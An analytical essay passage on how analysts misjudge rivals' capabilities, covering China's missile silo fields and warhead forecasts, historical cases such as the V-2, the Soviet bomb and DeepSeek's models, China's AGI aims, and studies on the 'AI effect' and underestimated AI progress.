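|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 | 15 months |
| Hami | March 2021 | July 26, 2021 | Under 5 months |
| Ordos | By mid-May 2021 | August 12, 2021 | About 3 months |

The delay probably shortened because researchers knew by then what to look for. China also built the later fields faster at the start, which would have made them easier to notice.

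The Global Times, a state-owned Chinese newspaper, reported suggestions that the supposed silos might be foundations for wind turbines (Arise News, *China Building Second Nuclear Missiles Base, Analysts Say*). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, written in late 2021, examined another site with roughly similar spacing. That site did contain turbines, but they were much smaller and looked quite different. By then workers had removed the shelters from more than 40 suspected silos, and the images showed what looked like silo hatches. At Jilantai, a satellite had apparently photographed a crew loading a missile. SpaceNews (2021) describes the work of an imagery analyst who did find a wind farm near the Yumen silos, but he thought it was there to power them.

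The researchers put the total at about 300 silos. They also warned of confirmation bias in their own work, because searching for sites that resemble Jilantai finds only sites that resemble it. Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* proposes narrowing the search by bedrock depth, slope, land cover and distance from a railway, criteria drawn from the three known fields. This would save time, but analysts could miss a fourth field built on different terrain.

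### What might be inside

A silo does not always hold a missile. In the late 1970s the United States planned to build 4,600 shelters and move 200 MX missiles among them, so that a Soviet attacker would have to destroy every shelter. China studied this plan in the 1980s and reportedly dug shallow holes disguised as silos instead. The layout at Yumen looks more like the American plan than like older Chinese missile bases. Jeffrey Lewis leaned strongly toward thinking that China was building more silos than missiles, while Eveleth was neutral.

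An analyst who counted the silos correctly could still be wrong about the number of warheads by a factor of four, because nobody could tell from the images how many silos would hold missiles or how many warheads each missile would carry. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in July 2021 that China had about 185 warheads for its ICBMs. If China put a single-warhead missile in every new silo at Yumen and Hami, it would have 415. If it used the newer DF-41 with three warheads each, it would have more than 875. If most of the silos were decoys, the number might hardly change.

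The uncertainty has since narrowed. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos, or about a third. That is too many for a program made up mostly of bluff, but a version of Lewis's view could still be right. In 2026 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China had about 400 ICBMs, no more than it had a year earlier, and might have 700 by 2035, according to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*, a Ukrainian news report.

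### Forty years of warhead forecasts

American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal were too high long before they were too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China had between 150 and 360 warheads and might have more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated the number in the low 200s. Missile forecasts were sometimes high too. A 2001 national estimate expected China to aim 75 to 100 ICBM warheads at the United States by 2015. That was probably a little high, since the Pentagon counted 50 to 60 Chinese ICBMs in 2015, some of which could not reach the American mainland, though a few could carry several warheads.

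The table shows what the Pentagon has published since 2020 in its annual report to Congress on China's forces.

| Edition | Warheads at the time | Forecast | Direction of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years | |
| November 2021 | No figure | Up to 700 by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030 | Sharply up |
| November 2022 | Over 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 | No new figure for 2030 |
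| October 2023 | Over 500 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Slightly up |
| December 2024 | Over 600 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Unchanged |
| December 2025 | Low 600s | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Unchanged |

The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of the Pentagon's report on China's military is the twenty-fifth and covers events up to the start of 2025. The Pentagon does not appear to have released a 2026 edition by early October 2026, though the previous two editions came out in December.

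The Pentagon's 2020 forecast was far too low. It expected China's arsenal to at least double within about a decade, but China reached that point in about two years, passing 400 warheads. The Pentagon then corrected the forecast in one large step and has barely changed its figure for 2030 since. By Nordhaus's test, this shows little sign of slow updating after 2020, though the series of forecasts is too short to rule it out.

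Some of the apparent growth may come from a low starting count. In July 2021 Korda and Kristensen estimated about 350 warheads, while the Pentagon's latest figure, which included only operational warheads, was still in the low 200s. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of about 600, close to the official figure. The arsenal grew by about 70 percent between 2021 and 2026 by the private researchers' count, and nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024 by the Pentagon's. Everyone agrees that it grew a great deal, but someone could dramatize or minimize the growth by choosing the baseline.

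The Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 warheads by 2030 may now be too high. The Pentagon reported that China produced warheads more slowly in 2024 than in previous years, though it called the wider military buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The Defense Intelligence Agency's figure for 2026 was again just over 600, with about 400 more expected within five years. To go from 600 in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 90 warheads a year, close to its pace between 2022 and 2024. It may be able to, since a pause in production can have many causes. But if the count stays near 600 for another year or two and the Pentagon keeps its forecast, it will be slow to update, this time toward a smaller threat.

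### Whether the agencies were surprised

The silos surprised the public, but they may not have surprised US intelligence agencies, which have better satellites and seldom announce what they see. Before the first silo field became public, the Pentagon wrote in three successive reports, from 2018 to 2020, that China appeared to be considering silos for the DF-41. In early 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who led US Strategic Command, said he expected China's nuclear stockpile to double within a decade, "if not triple or quadruple". That went further than the Pentagon's published forecast of a few months earlier.

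Officials acted afterwards as though they had already known about the silos. When Korda and Kristensen disclosed the Hami field, Strategic Command replied that this was the second time in two months the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. On August 12 Richard told people who liked looking at satellite images of China to "keep looking", according to The Washington Times (2021). Pentagon officials also mentioned a new site without giving its location. Lee published the Ordos find the same day.

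None of this proves that the agencies had identified the Yumen field before Eveleth did. An official who has just learned something from a newspaper has a reason to suggest he already knew it. The Pentagon issued its low 2020 forecast six months after construction began at Yumen, when builders had put up at most 11 shelters. Only declassified files could show whether its analysts missed the shelters, noticed them but didn't understand their purpose, or kept a higher forecast secret.

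A real change in China's plans explains the surprise over the silos better than analysts' slow updating does. China had kept about 20 silos for decades, then began building about 300 more in little more than a year. An analyst who extended the old trend perfectly would still have missed the increase. Secrecy mattered mainly because it hid the decision to build. China did not announce the silos, but it built them in open desert, where commercial satellites could photograph the work within weeks.

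The change was still part of a longer trend. China had been adding mobile missiles, replacing liquid fuel with solid fuel, and putting several warheads on some of its older missiles. The Federation of American Scientists lists these developments among nine possible reasons for the silos, along with long-standing Chinese worries about American missile defenses. An analyst following these developments could reasonably have expected a larger and better-protected force by 2030, but had much less reason to expect 300 silos in particular, or to expect them in 2021.

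China may now be testing something new. In July 2026, The War Zone's *Mysterious Rectangle ‘Silos’ Spotted At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base* described hardened rectangular structures with retractable roofs at the Jilantai base in Inner Mongolia, where the silo expansion began. Domes appeared at Jilantai before most of those in the large silo fields, so researchers have good reason to look for copies of the new structures elsewhere. They do not yet know what the structures are for, and China may never build them outside the test site.

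## Cases of misjudging a rival's route to a new technology

Researchers could recognize China's silos because countries build silos in much the same way. A new technology is harder to judge, since a rival may reach it by a method that nobody else is using. Analysts know their own country's method best. If they assume that the rival will use it too, they are mirror imaging, and they can reason their way to a confident wrong answer:

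1. We would build it this way.
2. Building it this way takes a certain input, such as a rare metal or an advanced chip.
3. The rival cannot get enough of that input.
4. The rival is therefore years away.

Small doubts about each premise add up, as they do with the harmless explanations for a neighbor's extra submarines. If the three premises are independent and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all are true is about 51 percent. The rival may have found another method, need less of the input than analysts expected, or have more of it than they knew.

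### The V-2 rocket

The V-2 was a German ballistic missile, 14 meters long, that carried a ton of explosive from the occupied Netherlands to London in about five minutes. The first one landed on September 8, 1944. British intelligence had known of German work on large rockets since November 1939, when an anonymous informant wrote to the naval attaché in Oslo. The British took the rocket seriously only in March 1943, after a hidden microphone recorded one captured German general mentioning it to another.

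Reginald Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, thought the most interesting cases were those in which the Germans succeeded where his own side's experts had failed or had never tried. Walker (1967), reviewing David Irving's *The Mare's Nest* in the CIA's journal, quotes Jones on "the prejudice that as we have not done something, it is impossible or foolish."

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, showed this prejudice. According to the popular history site Weapons and Warfare, he thought liquid fuel unmanageable, so he reasoned that a long-range rocket would have to burn solid fuel. Such a rocket would need several stages and would be so large that the Germans could not hide its launch sites. Cherwell concluded that the rocket was a "mare's nest", or illusion. Another article on the site states that in June 1943 everyone in the debate, including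 those who believed in the rocket, assumed that it would use solid fuel.

The physics shows why the fuel mattered so much. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the weight at launch and m₁ is the weight once the fuel has burned. A rocket needs a speed of roughly 1.8 kilometers per second to travel 320 kilometers. British rockets burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a thick steel case that had to withstand the full pressure of the burning charge. Suppose that fuel makes up a third of such a rocket's launch weight and the exhaust leaves at 2 kilometers per second. The rocket then reaches about 0.8 kilometers per second and falls to earth after some 65 kilometers. The V-2 had thin tanks and pumped its fuel into a small combustion chamber, so fuel made up about 70 percent of its launch weight. With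 the same exhaust speed, the formula gives 2.4 kilometers per second, which left enough after losses to gravity and air to reach London.

Cherwell's argument was therefore reasonable given his assumption that the rocket would use solid fuel. But that assumption was wrong even in Britain, where the engineer Isaac Lubbock had already run a small liquid-fuel rocket motor.

People who believed in the rocket made the opposite error and overestimated it. Air Scientific Intelligence's interim report *Miracle Weapons* (June 1943) put its weight at 40 to 80 tons, when it actually weighed about 13. According to Hunt's *Lost In Space*, Jones himself at first thought the rocket might carry a ten-ton warhead, and he revised the figure to one ton only in 1944. That summer the Home Secretary's ministry forecast more than 100,000 deaths a month, and he urged evacuating a million people from London. V-2s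 killed about 2,700 people in Britain over the whole campaign. Meanwhile, the Allies searched northern France for the giant launching tubes Cherwell had imagined and bombed sites they mistook for them, but the Germans launched the rockets from mobile trailers.

Cherwell also doubted that Germany would spend so much to deliver so little explosive. Doing so did make poor economic sense, but he wrongly assumed that Hitler would decide on that basis.

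British experts repeatedly misjudged German weapons during the war, even though they were often better scientists than the Germans. In 1940, for instance, an authority on radio waves insisted that a short-wave beam from Germany could not bend far enough around the earth to guide bombers over England. A search aircraft found the beam on June 21. In his 1947 lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones concluded that intelligence officers should treat an expert as a source on the laws of nature, who can be wrong like any other source, and should not give him the final word.

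The delay in judging the V-2 correctly had other causes. Walker blames the lack of a single organization for scientific intelligence and Cherwell's jealousy of Duncan Sandys, the politician in charge of the rocket investigation. The evidence was also poor. Hunt describes a prisoner, reliable on other subjects, who told interrogators of a 120-ton rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

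The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Nearly fourteen months earlier, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) had told President Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" but that "the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953." The test came about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one.

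Later accounts disagree about the size of the error. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that it was only "a few months", which is roughly right if measured from the earliest date. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts it at nearly three years, and a 2019 article by the historian William Burr puts it at one to four years. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that the bomb arrived at least five years earlier than predicted, but the 1948 memorandum they cite does not support that figure.

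Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, and Burr (2009) give the other estimates in the series.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one way of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |
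| August 24, 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Over three years, the analysts settled on the later, less accurate end of their original range. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, one CIA office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for it.

The analysts were wrong mainly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up nearly all the known rich ore outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys showed little inside it. The analysts concluded that the shortage would slow the Soviet bomb program, whatever help the Soviets got from captured German scientists or from spies. But the Soviets were mining poorer ore that the analysts did not know about.

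The best evidence that the estimate of Soviet ore was wrong came from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. From early 1947 he reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the amount was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they still believed their ore estimate, so they objected that known Soviet ore could not supply a project of that size and decided that the program was going badly.

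Mirror imaging explains less of this case than writers often suppose. The CIA admitted in its memorandum that its forecasts relied on American, British and Canadian experience. The dates suggest that American experience was a good guide to the Soviet timetable, though Steury concludes that it was a poor one. The Americans took a little over 31 months from their first working reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. The Soviets started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later.

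The June 1947 report included this calculation as a worst case. It assumed that the Soviets had just reached the American position of December 1942 and would advance at the American pace, which gave a date of January 1950, only about four months after the actual test. The analysts would have been closer if they had relied on this comparison instead of adding three years for a shortage of ore.

The two programs kept the same pace partly because the Soviets were copying the Americans. They had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, and their first device followed the American plutonium design. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two. In July 1950, five months after the British arrested Fuchs, the CIA still believed that spying on the wartime project had not helped the Soviets.

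### Iraq's uranium and India's tests

A country that wants a uranium bomb has to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of a rare isotope, uranium-235. During the Second World War the United States did this partly with calutrons, machines that send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. Calutrons used huge amounts of electricity for a small output. American engineers soon replaced them with a cheaper process, and the government later published much of the calutron design. By the 1980s Western governments were watching mainly for gas centrifuges, and they tried to keep countries like Iraq from getting the special metals and machine tools needed to build them.

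Iraq built calutrons. Its engineers could work from published descriptions and make many of the parts themselves, which attracted less attention than buying centrifuge equipment. Calutrons waste electricity, which made them look foolish to countries that needed material for thousands of bombs but mattered much less to a government that wanted a few. Outsiders understood the program only after the Gulf War of 1991, when a defector described it and UN inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. The US Air Force's official survey of the war found that planners had begun with two nuclear targets. Inspectors later identified more than twenty nuclear sites.

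The analysts were partly right. Iraq was also working on centrifuges, with foreign help, and the calutrons had produced far too little enriched uranium for a bomb by the time the war stopped them. The experts who thought calutrons inefficient therefore had a point, but they had failed to see that a state might use them anyway.

This mistake contributed to the false alarm of 2002. The presidential commission that reviewed intelligence on Iraq's weapons concluded in 2005 that analysts who remembered 1991 were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. When Iraq ordered high-strength aluminum tubes, the CIA decided they were for centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists correctly judged that the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. Jones's warning about experts therefore has limits, because these specialists were more accurate thanks to knowing from their own work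 what a centrifuge needed.

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 were a different kind of surprise because American officials misjudged India's intentions. Langan Riekhof and Lin list the tests as a newly acquired capability, but India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and was known to be able to do so again. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which took office that March, had promised in its manifesto to add nuclear weapons to India's forces, but American analysts expected the new government to hold back because testing would bring economic sanctions.

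George Tenet, the CIA director, asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah presented his conclusions on June 2, 1998, though most of his report remained secret. He told reporters that both intelligence officials and policymakers had assumed India's leaders would behave as Americans would. In terms of the four-step argument, the analysts knew that India had the method and the materials, and misjudged only what its leaders would consider worth the consequences.

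Jeremiah also found weaknesses unrelated to mirror imaging, including too few human sources and too few people to examine satellite images. India had hidden its preparations too. In 1995 American diplomats had tried to talk Indian officials out of a test by showing them satellite evidence of work at the test site, which helped India learn what to conceal. Even an analyst who avoided mirror imaging might therefore have missed the date.

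### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, who also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on December 26, 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as leading American models such as GPT-4o, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download both models.

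The claim about cost caused even more excitement. DeepSeek's technical report said training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many people compared this with the billions American companies were spending. On January 27 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

The number of chip hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per word fragment of training data for each parameter the model uses at a time. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The main run used 2.66 million chip hours, which works out to about 340 trillion calculations a second for each chip. The chips are rated for a maximum of about 990 trillion a second at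 the usual precision and twice that at the lower precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. DeepSeek therefore needed between 17 and 35 percent of the rated speed, which a competent team could comfortably achieve.

But $5.6 million was the cost of one training run, and DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The table compares it with two other figures. DeepSeek published the figure for R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of the company's computers, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that estimate.

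| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | The additional training that turned V3 into R1 |
| $5.6 million | The final training run of V3, at an assumed rental price |
| About $1.6 billion | Servers available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer |

Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, argued that month that V3's cost roughly fit the normal trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, and that one of his company's better models, trained nine to twelve months earlier, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, an American company could also have expected to train a similar model for under $10 million by early 2025. Amodei had an interest in playing down a rival and was arguing for tighter controls on chips, but his comparison is still fairer than comparing the cost of a single training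 run with a company's whole budget.

American officials had reasoned about Chinese AI much as their predecessors did about Soviet uranium. They believed that competitive AI needed large numbers of the most advanced chips, so they expected Chinese companies to fall well behind after Washington restricted exports of those chips to China in October 2022. Langan Riekhof and Lin say the mistake was assuming that better hardware is always the answer. DeepSeek's engineers instead fitted their software closely to the chips they had, an old technique that had become less common as computing power got cheaper every year.

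DeepSeek also had better chips than the word "restricted" suggests. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. For the most common AI work, the H800 calculated as fast as the restricted H100, but it exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. Washington did not close this loophole until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time, which hid most of the delay. Officials had therefore overestimated both how much hardware a good model needed and how much the rules had limited DeepSeek's hardware.

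China had hidden very little of this. Before R1 appeared, anyone could have known the following:

- Chinese media reported in 2023 that High-Flyer was among the few Chinese companies with at least 10,000 advanced chips.
- In February 2024 DeepSeek published the training method that it later used for R1.
- In May 2024 it released V2, which had the main design features of V3 and was so cheap to use that it started a price war in China.
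- On November 20, 2024, it opened a preview of R1 to the public.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, adds that SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times and that some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in the fall of 2024. These signs look more telling in hindsight than they would have then, because dozens of Chinese companies were training models and an analyst would have needed a reason to pick DeepSeek.

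Langan Riekhof and Lin write that DeepSeek's R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, and they blame a lack of regular contact between the two groups. For the researchers' view, they cite an article in which Stanford professors discussed DeepSeek after the release, which doesn't show how many researchers had expected it. The Cipher Brief article reports that the release also surprised many leading AI developers.

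OpenAI's experience may explain the disagreement, because it shows that people in the industry could foresee the pace of progress without foreseeing who would make it. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with the government, said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025). DeepSeek caught up about five months later, so the forecast was accurate. But OpenAI had expected the first competitor to catch up to be American, and Mulligan called the moment "jarring".

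Some of DeepSeek's progress may have come from American models. OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it collected to train V3 contained some text written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not include this text deliberately. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that distillation campaigns by Chinese companies are serious but do not fully explain the companies' results, since American researchers recognize real innovations in the companies' published work. As with the Soviet bomb, a forecast based only on what a rival could invent would miss the progress it could make by copying.

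### Other explanations, and limits that do bind

Secrecy, inattention and poor communication could have produced most of these surprises without any mirror imaging. Secrecy was clearly important in the Soviet case. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers had reported that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. But Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes how two RAND researchers later traced early Soviet atomic work largely from Soviet journals in the Library of Congress. None of the about 80 estimates that the responsible CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

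DeepSeek published its methods, so the surprise it caused may be due to poor communication between intelligence agencies and US companies rather than secrecy. According to the Cipher Brief article, American intelligence officers face heavy bureaucratic hurdles before they can contact US companies, because their agencies treat such contact as collecting foreign intelligence. Nobody outside the government can yet tell whether the agencies missed DeepSeek or warned officials who paid no attention, because the relevant files are secret.

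These explanations can also reinforce one another. If officials believe that China can't build a competitive model, they have little reason to ask for reports on Chinese laboratories or to call an engineer who reads Chinese papers. Historians can separate the causes better with records of how analysts responded to contrary evidence. Such records exist for the calcium at Bitterfeld and for Cherwell's objections to the rocket, so the evidence for a mistaken technical assumption is strongest there. For DeepSeek, the evidence is mostly what officials said afterwards.

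All five cases are also famous because somebody was wrong, so they can't show how often analysts judge a rival by their own country's experience and are right. The skeptics judged China's jet engines this way and were right, because jet engines are hard for every country to build.

Some reasoning from one's own experience is sound, because the laws of physics are the same in every country. Chan testified that the chip restrictions still constrain Chinese chipmaking. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they make their best chips with older machines in several passes, which ruins more of the chips and raises the cost. He judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up China's own chip industry in the long run. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025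 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

Even a real shortage can be a poor guide to when a rival will succeed, because the rival adapts to it. At the time of the Soviet bomb, R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, noted that the United States had been cautious about how long it left uranium in its reactors. The Soviets had less uranium, so he expected them to leave theirs in longer, accept the extra risk and get twice as much plutonium from each ton. He added that their stockpile might be half as large if they did not. Arneson used American knowledge of reactors but asked what a capable engineer would do with Soviet supplies, which is the kind of reasoning red teams try to make routine.

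### Whether China seeks artificial general intelligence

Mirror imaging can exaggerate a threat as well as hide one. During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany was racing them to an atomic bomb, partly because they knew they would be racing in Germany's place. In late 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German project was small and years behind. When the Americans captured Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, his group had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, although Steury writes that he was on the verge of building a bomb.

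Analysts now face a similar question about China. The leading US laboratories say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Such a program makes more sense if Beijing is also trying to reach AGI first.

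Several specialists think China is not focused on AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies are "playing a different game". According to an essay in American Affairs, the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

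Chinese company leaders, however, often talk openly about AGI, as Liang and Alibaba do. Translation adds to the confusion. The newsletter High Capacity points out that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that official documents often use it for ordinary support for computing centers, data and applications. An American who reads "AGI" in a translated city plan may imagine a far more ambitious project than the city intended.

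Others believe that China does want AGI but expects to reach it differently. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe Chinese support for AI in robots and drones as partly a path to AGI. Some Chinese researchers doubt that larger language models will get there and think that machines must learn by acting in the physical world. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an earlier study from the same Georgetown University center, CSET, recommends judging Chinese science "on its own terms". If these researchers are right, an analyst who looks only for giant language models could repeat Cherwell's mistake and conclude that China isn't trying to build AGI.

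Spending doesn't show how much Beijing cares about AGI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Chan puts the planned spending of the four largest American cloud companies at $650 billion for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. A government could accept the lower figure because it cared little about AGI, or because it cared a great deal but couldn't buy the chips. Beijing would reveal more if it took scarce advanced chips away from ordinary industrial uses and gave them to one or two laboratories for very large training runs.

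*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a "messy" mixture of them. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. This seems the best reading of the present evidence because it fits both China's official plans and its companies' ambitions. It also means that China's aims may be changing gradually. An analyst who decided in 2024 that Beijing had little interest in AGI should compare its newest plans with its 2017 national AI strategy, because each year's documents may differ only slightly from the last.

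## Evidence on the AI effect and moving standards

To judge how far Chinese AI has come, an analyst needs a standard that stays the same from year to year, but people who judge AI have often changed theirs. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, in the 2004 edition of her history *Machines Who Think*, called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter popularized a shorter version that he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

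Chess is the usual example. Hofstadter guessed in the same book that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess. In 1996 he conceded that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. The next year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue could only play chess, and critics dismissed the win as brute force.

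He had changed his standard, but he had also learned from Deep Blue that skill at chess isn't fair evidence of general ability in a machine, as it is in a person. Changing the standard after every success is a problem, though, because an observer who stopped counting chess as evidence in 1997, then Go, then translation, might have a decent reason each time and still never conclude that machines had gained very much.

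### What the experiments measured

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin borrowed the name "AI effect" for a series of experiments published in 2023. As Simmons (2023) describes in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, they listed 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, such as using logic and language, while the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality or holding beliefs. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw the two groups this way. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

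People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes higher. In further experiments, Santoro and Monin tested other explanations, such as participants guessing what the researchers wanted, and found that simply mentioning AI's progress was enough to produce the effect. The experiments included nearly 5,000 people, according to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. With 400 people in each group, researchers would usually detect a shift as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so the result could be reliable without being large.

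Santoro and Monin also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but this did not happen. Participants who read about AI still thought logic just as essential to being human. This part of the prediction is the closest to what McCorduck described, so the experiments support her idea less than the paper's title suggests. The participants were judging what makes someone human, which is different from judging how much a machine's success proves. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

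A later study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), did find the downgrade. It divided 240 participants into three groups. One read that systems like ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, another read that robots were still primitive, and the third read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 in the first group, 5.20 in the second (0.59 standard deviations higher) and 5.01 in the third (0.46 higher). A second experiment with 350 people gave a similar result.

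The scale makes this hard to interpret. Someone who learns that ChatGPT can plan may decide that planning has become more essential for robots, and so give a lower number without thinking it any less essential for people. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) likewise found that people considered agency and feeling less uniquely human after seeing a language model's responses. This change may just be a reasonable response to what they had seen.

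Experiments on art come closer to measuring whether people discount AI's work, because they keep the work the same and change only the label. *Defending humankind* (2023) found that people liked an artwork less when they believed AI had made it, especially if they thought of creativity as uniquely human. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a similar and persistent bias against AI writing. But people may reasonably care who wrote a poem, whereas authorship has no bearing on whether a proof is correct. None of these studies tested how people judge AI's progress over several years.

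### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts offer a better check on whether people underrate AI's progress, because people record them before they know the result. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions in many subjects, to rise from 44 to 57.1 percent within a year or so. The actual score reached 67.5 percent, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts.

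In a larger exercise in 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted developments in AI, climate technology and other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to AI developments that later occurred.

| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
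|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These are bad misses, but they are not independent. Better language models caused all four results, so a forecaster who misjudged language models was likely to be wrong on all four. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply expect too little of every new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

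The institute has since begun surveying a panel every month. In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

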